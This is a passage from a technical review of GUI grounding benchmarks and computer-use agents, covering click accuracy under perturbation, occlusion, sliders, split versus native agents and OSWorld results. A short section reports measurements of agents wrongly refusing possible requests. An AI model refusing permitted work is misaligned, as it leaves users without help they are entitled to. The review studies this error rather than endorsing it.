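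Zooming out lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. *GUI-Perturbed* attributes this to models remembering where elements usually are at a fixed scale. But zooming out to 70% also halves the area of every target, and smaller targets are harder for all these models, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

Restyling the page changed the outcome of 15% of the clicks, but average accuracy barely changed because 378 clicks went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right. Two runs with nearly the same score can therefore fail on different items.

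### Different positions on the screen

In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) moved a simple icon, such as a red star, through a 40 by 40 grid of positions on ten desktop screenshots. With three styles of icon, this gave 48,000 test images. All five open models missed far more often in some areas of the screen than in others. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B were weaker towards the right, and Qwen3-VL-32B was weaker in a band near the middle.

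A model's blind zone is the fifth of the grid where it performed worst. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy was on average 11.3 points lower for targets inside these zones. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 36.8% inside its blind zone and 52.9% outside.

Targets in different places may also differ in difficulty, so the group then moved the targets themselves. They shifted the whole screenshot, and whatever left one edge came back in at the opposite edge:

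*x′* = (*x* + Δ*x*) mod *W*

*y′* = (*y* + Δ*y*) mod *H*

Here *W* and *H* are the image's width and height. Shifting the image 600 pixels to the right would move the Save button in the earlier sections from *x* = 1540 to 2140 − 1920 = 220. Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross the zone's boundary changed accuracy by 0.6 points or less, so the drop came from the targets' new position, not from the cut in the image.

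One plausible cause is uneven training data, since toolbars and menus usually occupy the same parts of the screen. Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on artificial data with no targets in one part of the screen. When the gap was a vertical or horizontal band, the model still scored about 95%. When the gap was a single patch, so the model had no examples with that combination of coordinates, it scored 77.4%.

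Adding training examples with targets in the blind zones helped only slightly. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro after ordinary fine-tuning, 61.5% with extra examples in its blind zones, and 60.4% with the same number of extra examples in random places.

### Overlapping windows

*WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) built crowded desktops by stacking 585 real window screenshots on a Windows background, then tested SeeClick, OS-Atlas, UGround, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfiGUI-G1 on 1,356 instructions. The number of windows hardly mattered, as the best three models scored between 70% and 80% with up to 12 windows on the screen. But their scores fell from over 75% when the target was fully visible to under 20% when 30% to 50% of it was visible.

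The group also combined the difficulties into levels. People checked the labels at each one:

| Windows | Visible part of the target | InfiGUI-G1-7B | Boxes that people judged accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% |
| 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% |
| 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% |
| 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% |

At the hardest level, about a fifth of the labels are bad, but the model missed nearly nine targets in ten, so bad labels explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. The test is also harder than real use, where a person would bring the right window to the front before clicking.

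### Targets that appear only after an action

An agent often has to act before its target appears. In *IGG*, Kim, Son and Oh (2026) built 601 such tasks in 16 imitations of well-known applications, including Gmail and Figma. The model can scroll, move the pointer, drag, wait or click, and must click the target within eight actions. The instruction names the target but not the steps needed to reveal it.

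| What reveals the target | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling | 15.0% | 86.2% | 93.3% |
| Hovering to tell similar elements apart | 22.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Opening a menu, tab or panel | 26.0% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
| Closing a pop-up | 56.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Waiting for a control to become active | 95.7% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Waiting for or turning a carousel | 25.9% | 37.9% | 97.8% |
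| Dragging something out of the way | 1.7% | 40.0% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 30.8% | 79.4% | 94.6% |

Fifteen people did only three tasks of each type, so their scores are rougher than the models'.

Kim and colleagues then gave Qwen3-VL-8B different amounts of help. Naming the type of action it needed, such as scrolling, raised its score from 30.8% to 33.9%. Describing the whole procedure raised it to 56.9%, and carrying it out for the model raised it to 81.9%. They conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out the action, such as scrolling the correct panel by the correct distance. But in many failed runs the model never attempted the action. It made no drag in any of the 59 failed runs that needed one, and it didn't scroll in 207 of the 247 that needed scrolling.

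Training reduced the problem for Qwen3-VL-8B, which learned from successful recordings, with extra weight on rare actions, and then through reinforcement learning in the live environments. Its accuracy on 120 tasks outside the training set rose from 40.0% to 59.2%. It solved five of the eight tasks that needed a drag.

### A phone screen through a camera

An assistant in smart glasses may have only a camera image of the user's phone. For *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) displayed 536 phone screenshots on real phones and photographed each with four head-worn devices in four kinds of light. They used the same 3,250 instructions for the screenshots and the photographs, and made two intermediate versions to find out where accuracy is lost. They ran the two commercial models on a subset of the images.

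| Image | Ten open models, average | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.8% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Screenshot shrunk to the phone's size in the photograph | 85.4% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| Screenshot pasted onto the phone in the photograph | 77.7% | 89.0% | 95.0% |
| Photograph | 48.5% | 58.4% | 70.3% |

The small size, the angle and the background together lowered the open models' accuracy by 17 points. Replacing the pasted screenshot with a real camera image lowered it by another 29. Reflections, banding on the screen and lost text detail may all contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Accuracy was lowest in direct sunlight.

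Cropping around the first answer raised the open models' average to 59.4%, and straightening the photographed screen raised it to 63.0%. Wang and colleagues also trained UI-Venus-2-9B to represent a target in a photograph internally the same way it represents that target in a screenshot. This raised its score from 55.1% to 64.5%, and to 69.6% with cropping. The results matter for wearable assistants, but are weak evidence about agents that receive clean screenshots from their own computers.

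### Dragging, sliders and exact states

A drag needs a correct start point and a correct end point. If a model gets each point right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes 81% of drags and 59% of paths with five points.

Setting a slider also takes much more precision than clicking a button. Suppose a volume slider runs from pixel 700 to pixel 900 on a 1920-pixel-wide screen, so each percent takes up 2 pixels. To set the volume to 77%, the agent must release the handle within 1 pixel of *x* = 854. On a 0-to-1000 scale, only the horizontal coordinate 445 works, whereas 41 work for the Save button. The right action also depends on the control's current state. A switch that is already on needs no click, and a counter that must go from 3 to 7 needs four.

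Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineState-Bench*, collected 2,209 cases in which the instruction specifies an exact state, such as a slider value or a date. They cover 23 types of control on desktops, phones and the web. The model gives one point to locate the control and another to operate it, and the benchmark reports four success rates:

- **Locating the control:** the first point is inside the control.
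- **Locating the operating region:** the second point is inside the small part that changes the state, such as the right spot on a slider's track.
- **Exact state, by control:** the first point is inside the control's box as it would be after the change, and the control reaches the required state.
- **Exact state, by operating region:** the second point is inside the operating region as it would be after the change, and the control reaches the required state.

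| Model | Control | Operating region | Exact state, by control | Exact state, by operating region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-7B | 53.0% | 22.8% | 36.6% | 22.8% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 42.0% | 10.0% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.4% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| ShowUI-2B | 25.8% | 4.6% | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| CogAgent-9B | 23.7% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |

The 22.8% figure is the best model's average over the three platforms. The second and fourth columns are almost identical, probably because the screenshots are static. No control moves, so a point in the right region nearly always counts as reaching the right state.

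Models often found a control but missed the part that operates it. In a breakdown by control type, UGround found 82.1% of the sliders but never hit the right spot on one. It found 96.7% of the plus and minus controls and hit the right button in 80.0%. Other parts of the breakdown look faulty, because every model scored zero at locating date pickers, drop-down lists and star ratings, which are ordinary controls. If the overall scores include those zeros, the averages are too low.

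Ji and colleagues also gave the models hints from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each made up of a description of the target and a predicted box around it. Averaged over the two sources, the hints raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's exact-state success by 14.9 points, to about 25%. The description alone added almost nothing. Better localisation therefore helps, but most attempts still failed even with a box.

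### Rare actions and agent failures

In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, a study with Microsoft researchers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 complete work, web and gaming tasks in a Windows virtual machine and examined why it failed. In the work tasks, the most common cause was putting the pointer in the wrong place. Such errors were far more frequent in complex actions, such as dragging, than in simple clicks. The group concludes that rare, varied actions cause a disproportionate share of the failures, and suspects that the reason is a lack of training data.

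The CUActSpot benchmark has 206 hand-made examples of clicking, dragging and drawing. The targets are ordinary controls, text, tables, shapes on a canvas and parts of photographs. One example requires a click just before a given phrase to place the text cursor. The model's points must fall in the correct regions, and in the right order if order matters. Some examples also have forbidden regions, so that a model can't succeed by putting points all over the screen.

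To make training data, the group rendered scenes with code that records the position of every table cell, letter and shape. OpenAI's o3 then wrote tasks, such as moving an arrow so that its tip touches an ellipse, and worked out the coordinates. The group trained Phi-Ground-Any, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the resulting 50 million examples. Adding new types of target helped more than adding examples of one type, and often improved the model on the other types too.

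The next table compares it with other models. For the last column, GPT-5.4 planned every step on OSWorld and the listed model supplied the coordinates.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |

The two models with the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores did worst on the other two tests. One reason for their low CUActSpot scores may be that they rarely output a drag. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B made none in the 120 tasks that Kim and colleagues set aside for testing. The OSWorld scores differ by roughly 15 to 25 tasks, so the exact order there is uncertain.

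Further training on clicks in common programs raised Phi-Ground-Any's ScreenSpot-Pro score from 26.3% to 41.5% but lowered its CUActSpot score from 44.4% to 36.5%. Training only for the standard benchmark can therefore make a model worse at other actions.

### Kinds of error

Many misses are clicks on the wrong element. In *WinDeskGround*, UGround had to click a video player's "Like" button but clicked the same icon in the window behind it. When another window half covered a "Paste" option, it clicked a fully visible icon that looked similar. *GUI-Perturbed* describes models that confuse a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar, since both are white rectangles near the top. Others click the label "First Name" instead of the field below it. ShowUI made the same kind of error when it confused the two zoom icons.

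In other cases, the model identifies the right element but puts the point in the wrong place. It may miss a small button by a few pixels or release a slider at the wrong value. *GUI-Perturbed* also found cases where the model named the correct element in its reasoning and then wrote unrelated coordinates. Cropping can correct a near miss but would be much less likely to correct this kind of error.

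Some misses come from ambiguous instructions. Three people checked 100 *WinDeskGround* examples and judged that 85% of the instructions described one element clearly. The share of examples with several valid targets rose from 4.6% at the easiest level to 15.4% at the hardest. More specific instructions can remove these errors, but a better grounding model can't.

Finally, the target may not exist, in which case the agent should stop. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes how to generate instructions with missing targets from real screenshots. An instruction may mention a blue button when the button is red, a second product when there is only one, or an item under $500 when the only item costs $842.03. These mismatches are harder to recognise than the unrelated screenshots on which JEDI's refusal training failed.

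Models also make errors by refusing too readily. *MEGA-GUI* (2025), a paper on a multi-stage grounding system, measures refusals on the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G and wrongful refusals on the 510 possible ones. A model that refused 10% of the possible requests could lose up to 51 correct answers, nearly as many as the 54 it could gain by refusing every impossible request.

### What the strongest models have and have not reduced

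Newer models make far fewer wrong-element and off-target errors on ordinary clicks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-5.5 also handles scrolling, menus and pop-ups well, but it still had difficulty with dragging and moving targets. GPT-5.4 got only 43.8% of CUActSpot's text tasks right. It is unclear whether newer models refuse impossible requests more reliably, because the ScreenSpot-Pro scores their developers report don't measure refusals.

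Most of these tests have not yet included the strongest models:

| Test | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|
| *GUI-Perturbed* | GTA1-7B |
| *ScreenHaystack* | Qwen3-VL-32B, UI-Venus-7B |
| *WinDeskGround* | InfiGUI-G1-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
| *FineState-Bench* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| CUActSpot | GPT-5.4 |
| *IGG* | GPT-5.5 |
| *GlassGround* | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna |

None of these studies reports a result for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos 5 or Gemini 4. A high overall score doesn't rule out the same weaknesses in these models. GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro's targets, and if all those misses fell within one fifth of the items, its accuracy on that fifth would be only about 64%.

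## Does a computer-use agent need a separate model for locating elements?

In mid-2025, adding a separate grounding model could more than double the number of tasks an agent finished, because the best planners were bad at clicking. By late 2026, the strongest agents were general models that plan and click by themselves. A separate grounding model still helps a planner that clicks badly, and a very small one can run on a phone.

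### Two ways to build an agent

A split agent consists of a planner and a grounder. At each step, the planner receives the user's goal, the screenshot and the past actions, and writes one instruction, such as "click the Save button at the bottom right". The grounder receives only that instruction and the screenshot, and returns a point on the button. A native agent is a single model that receives the same inputs as the planner and writes the click itself.

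A developer can replace the planner in a split agent when a better one comes out, and keep the grounder. Upgrading a native agent means retraining or replacing the whole model, and training that improves its planning can make its clicks less accurate. A split agent's log also shows the planner's instruction next to the grounder's click, which makes it easier to tell which model made a mistake.

The weak point of a split agent is the instruction the planner sends to the grounder. If a screen has two gear icons and the planner writes "click the gear icon", the grounder has to guess which one, because it isn't given the goal. If the planner describes a button that isn't on the screen, most grounders click something anyway. A native agent has the goal and the history available when it chooses where to click.

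A split agent also runs two models at every step, and both usually process the screenshot. The extra run adds little computation if the grounder is small. A native agent runs one model per step and can send several actions per screenshot. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 took 190 turns per task when it sent one action per turn and 103 when it could send several. It finished 18.5% of tasks with one action per turn and 20.6% with several, at about the same cost of over $70 per task.

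Screenshots can show private messages or bank details. Running the grounder on the user's device doesn't protect this information if a planner in the cloud receives the same screenshot. To keep it private, every model that processes the screen must run locally, which is easier to arrange with one small native model than with two models.

### A grounder small enough for a phone

GoClick (April 2026) is a grounder with 230 million parameters, while most grounding VLMs have at least 2.5 billion. At two bytes per parameter, GoClick needs about 0.46 GB of memory. A 2.5-billion-parameter model needs about 5 GB, which is too much for many phones.

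Li and colleagues first fine-tuned small ordinary VLMs, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, but these reached only moderate accuracy. Florence-2, the model OmniParser V2 uses for captions, worked better. Its encoder processes the image and the instruction together, and a compact decoder writes the coordinates. The decoder doesn't need the general conversational ability that takes up much of an ordinary VLM.

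A small model also has less room for unhelpful training data. Li and colleagues cut their training set from 10.8 million examples to 3.8 million, and accuracy rose. They removed outdated interface designs and all the examples in which the model had to describe an element instead of finding it. They also reduced the share of data from other tasks that had many unhelpful examples.

In the GoClick agent, a cloud model such as GPT-4o plans each step, and GoClick runs on the device to locate the elements. This combination got more steps right than commercial models did when working alone or choosing from numbered marks on the screenshot. The agent still has to wait for the planner's answer over the network at every step, so a fast grounder removes only part of the delay.

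### OSWorld and OSWorld-Verified

The usual test of whole tasks is OSWorld, which the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024. An agent works in a virtual machine with real programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Chrome. When it stops, a script checks the machine's final state and marks the task as passed or failed. OSWorld has 369 tasks, and a typical one takes a person about two minutes.

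XLANG Lab published a corrected version of OSWorld in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). It fixed over 300 task problems, according to the news site gentic.news. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. With a limit of 50 steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 26.0% on the original and 35.8% on OSWorld-Verified, although differences in the agent software may explain part of the gap.

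### GPT-4o with a separate grounder

Xie and colleagues, who built the OSWorld-G test set, also tested whether their JEDI grounders help an agent finish tasks. GPT-4o planned each step and wrote an instruction, which a JEDI model turned into coordinates. The researchers left out all other agent components to keep them from influencing the result. They ran each JEDI agent four times and averaged the scores.

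| Agent | Step limit | OSWorld | Windows Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | Not given | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-72B | 15 | 17.0% | – |
| GPT-4o with JEDI-3B | 15 | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o with JEDI-7B | 15 | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o with JEDI-7B | 100 | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Aguvis-72B alone | 15 | 10.3% | – |
| UI-TARS-72B alone | 50 | 22.7% | – |
| OpenAI's Operator alone | 50 | 32.6% | – |

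The paper's main result is a rise from 5% to 27%, but part of that came from a higher step limit. With a limit of 15 steps, JEDI-7B raised the score to 22.7%. Planning also mattered, since Aguvis-72B finished 10.3% of the tasks by itself and 17.0% when GPT-4o planned for it.

A 3-billion-parameter grounder paired with a general model roughly matched UI-TARS-72B, the strongest open native agent in the comparison, and took fewer steps. However, the pair relied on GPT-4o as the general model.

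### Training one model to plan and click

ByteDance built UI-TARS (2025) as a native agent on top of Qwen2-VL. It first fine-tuned the model on labelled screenshots and on recorded tasks with a short passage of reasoning before each action. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. Each pair contained a mistaken step, such as continuing to click in the wrong menu, and a corrected one, such as closing the menu. The successor model, UI-TARS-2, also learned by trial and error in live environments.

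When one model does both jobs, supervised training on long reasoning often makes its clicks less accurate, a conflict that *GUI-Libra* (February 2026) examines. The paper's dataset averages 210 tokens of reasoning per step. If the action takes 20 tokens, it makes up only about 9% of the tokens in the training loss, so the model mostly learns to write reasoning.

GUI-Libra trains on a mix of examples that include reasoning and examples that go straight to the action, and it gives the action and coordinate tokens more weight in the loss. If each action token counted five times, for instance, the action's share in the example above would rise from 9% to 32%.

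Reinforcement learning on recorded tasks can fail to reward a correct step. Someone filling in a form can start with the name or the email address, but the recording contains only one order, so a model that starts with the other field gets no reward. GUI-Libra therefore reduces the effect of answers marked wrong. It also penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point, a penalty that many recent projects had dropped.

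The 8-billion-parameter model gained 12.2 points on AndroidWorld, 8.7 on a live version of Mind2Web, and 11.3 on the web tasks in WebArena-Lite-v2. Training used only existing open recordings, about 81,000 steps, with no live practice. The scores measure task completion, so the gains reflect better planning as well as better clicking.

### How general models took over

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows how the balance changed. Yutori sells agents and copies the scores from the official results. All the scores below use a 100-step limit, and nearly all come from a single run. The native agents worked only from screenshots and, unlike the GTA1 agents, could not write code as a separate kind of action.

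| Date | Agent | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | UI-TARS-72B | Native, specialised | 27.1% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's o3 with JEDI-7B | Split | 51.0% |
| July 2025 | o3 with GTA1 | Split | 53.1% |
| October 2025 | UI-TARS-2 | Native, specialised | 53.1% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Native, general | 62.9% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 with GTA1 | Split | 63.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Native, general | 72.1% |
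| April 2026 | Holo3-35B | Native, specialised | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Native, general | 86.0% |

Split agents led in the summer of 2025. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 as the planner then raised GTA1's score by 10 points, which shows how useful it can be to swap planners. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly the same score in the same month without a separate grounding model, and later general models scored well above it. Specialised training can still help, since Holo3 scored higher than any general model on the leaderboard at the time.

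The companies' products changed in the same way. OpenAI's specialised computer-use model scored about 31% in July 2025, and its later general models operate computers themselves. Google announced computer use as a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Developers had previously needed a dedicated Gemini 2.5 model (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*).

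Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system built around models that can also write code, has the highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%. The leaderboard doesn't show whether the agent has a separate grounder.

### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

The best models score above 80% on OSWorld-Verified, which leaves little room to separate them. In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by following a PDF guide, finding receipts in an email account, checking them against bank records and reacting to a new email that arrives while it works.

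A script checks each finished task against about 27 checkpoints on average. This gives each task *i* a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are two ways to combine the scores of *N* tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new software by themselves, gives the formulas:

partial score = 100 × (Σ *s*ᵢ) / *N*

all-or-nothing score = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Suppose four tasks score 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The partial-credit score is 70% and the all-or-nothing score is 25%. An agent that files an expense claim correctly except for one account code may earn most of the partial credit, but the finance department will still reject the claim.

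The choice of metric can change a ranking. In the table below, GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but finished fewer tasks. The June results come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the offline results come from OpenAI. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists both scores for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Version of the test | Partial | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
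| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026, offline tasks | 65.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026, offline tasks | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026, offline tasks | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The offline set contains the 82 tasks that work without an internet connection. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra may not be real. Developers tend to feature the partial score in their announcements, while the research group Epoch AI charts the all-or-nothing score.

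OSWorld 2.0 scores do not seem to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. But only about a third of its public tasks rely mainly on graphical software.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026) tested agents on six platforms in November, giving them only screenshots as input. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average score, 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 all beat people on Linux, but the best model finished only 41.7% of the iPhone tasks and 54.2% of the Mac tasks. These differences between platforms resemble the gaps in grounding data, but the study doesn't test whether problems with clicking cause them.

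### Does more accurate clicking finish more tasks?

GPT-6 Astra scored 15.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ScreenSpot-Pro and 6.9 points higher on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0. Better clicking may not be the only reason for the OSWorld gain, because the two models differ in many other ways. Astra also scored 57.9% to Sol's 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks with nothing to click. OpenAI reports that Astra keeps track of changing requirements better and asks more useful questions, both of which help on OSWorld 2.0.

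The 6.9-point gap is also uncertain. On 82 tasks, it equals full credit on fewer than six. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Sol at 62.7% instead of 65.7%, which would widen the gap to about 10 points.

Better grounding does not always lead to more completed tasks. GPT-5.5 scored about 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on ScreenSpot-Pro in the GUI-Lens tests, but Opus 4.7 completed more OSWorld 2.0 tasks. One reason is that these agents can often work without the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the screen.

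A fair test keeps the planner the same and changes only the grounder. The experiment with GPT-4o did this, and so do some entries on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard that use o3 as the planner:

| Step limit | o3 alone | o3 with JEDI-7B | o3 with GTA1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.1% | 42.4% | – |
| 50 | 17.2% | 50.6% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 23.0% | 51.0% | 53.1% |

Adding JEDI-7B raised scores by about 30 points at every step limit, so a planner that clicks badly gains a great deal from a competent grounder. Further gains in grounding accuracy helped much less. GTA1-7B scores about 10 points higher than JEDI-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, but the agents using it scored 2 points lower at 50 steps and 2 points higher at 100, even though they could also write code. JEDI-7B beat JEDI-3B by about 3 points on each of three click tests, but by only 0.3 points, about one task, on OSWorld.

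A separate grounder can reduce the number of tasks a newer planner completes. In the CUActSpot study, GPT-5.4 finished fewer OSWorld tasks with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's coordinates than with its own. This may be partly because the grounder received only a sentence, while GPT-5.4 had access to the whole plan.

So better clicking seems to help an agent only up to a point, after which other abilities matter more. *OSWorld 2.0* reaches a similar conclusion from recordings of failed runs. The agents mostly lost track of requirements, missed new messages, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. In one purchasing task, a chat message changed the budget rules partway through, but the agent kept following the old ones.

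Some failures did involve the screen. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up kept moving, and the agent clicked where the pop-up's close button had been in the last screenshot. The agent had located the button correctly in that screenshot, so higher click accuracy on still images wouldn't have helped.

### Errors over 50 steps

Small differences in click accuracy can matter in a long task. If a task takes 50 clicks, each click lands on its target with probability *p*, and a single miss ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is *p*⁵⁰. That is 8% at 95% accuracy and 61% at 99%.

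Now suppose the agent notices a share *d* of its misses, undoes any damage and tries again. The chance *q* that a step ends well is the chance of hitting at once plus the chance of missing, noticing and then succeeding:

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *q*, so *q* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.9, *q* is 0.95 / 0.955 = 0.9948, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps is 0.9948⁵⁰, or 77%.

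| Clicks that hit | No recovery | Half of misses repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7% | 58% |
| 95% | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| 99% | 61% | 78% | 95% |

An agent that hits 95% of its targets and corrects 90% of its misses finishes more tasks than one that hits 99% and corrects none. The corrections add an average of about two clicks to a 50-step task.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent and that the agent can undo them. Real agents often repeat the same wrong click, and some misses have permanent effects, such as sending an unfinished email. Others do no harm because the click lands on an empty part of the window.

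The agents tested in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.
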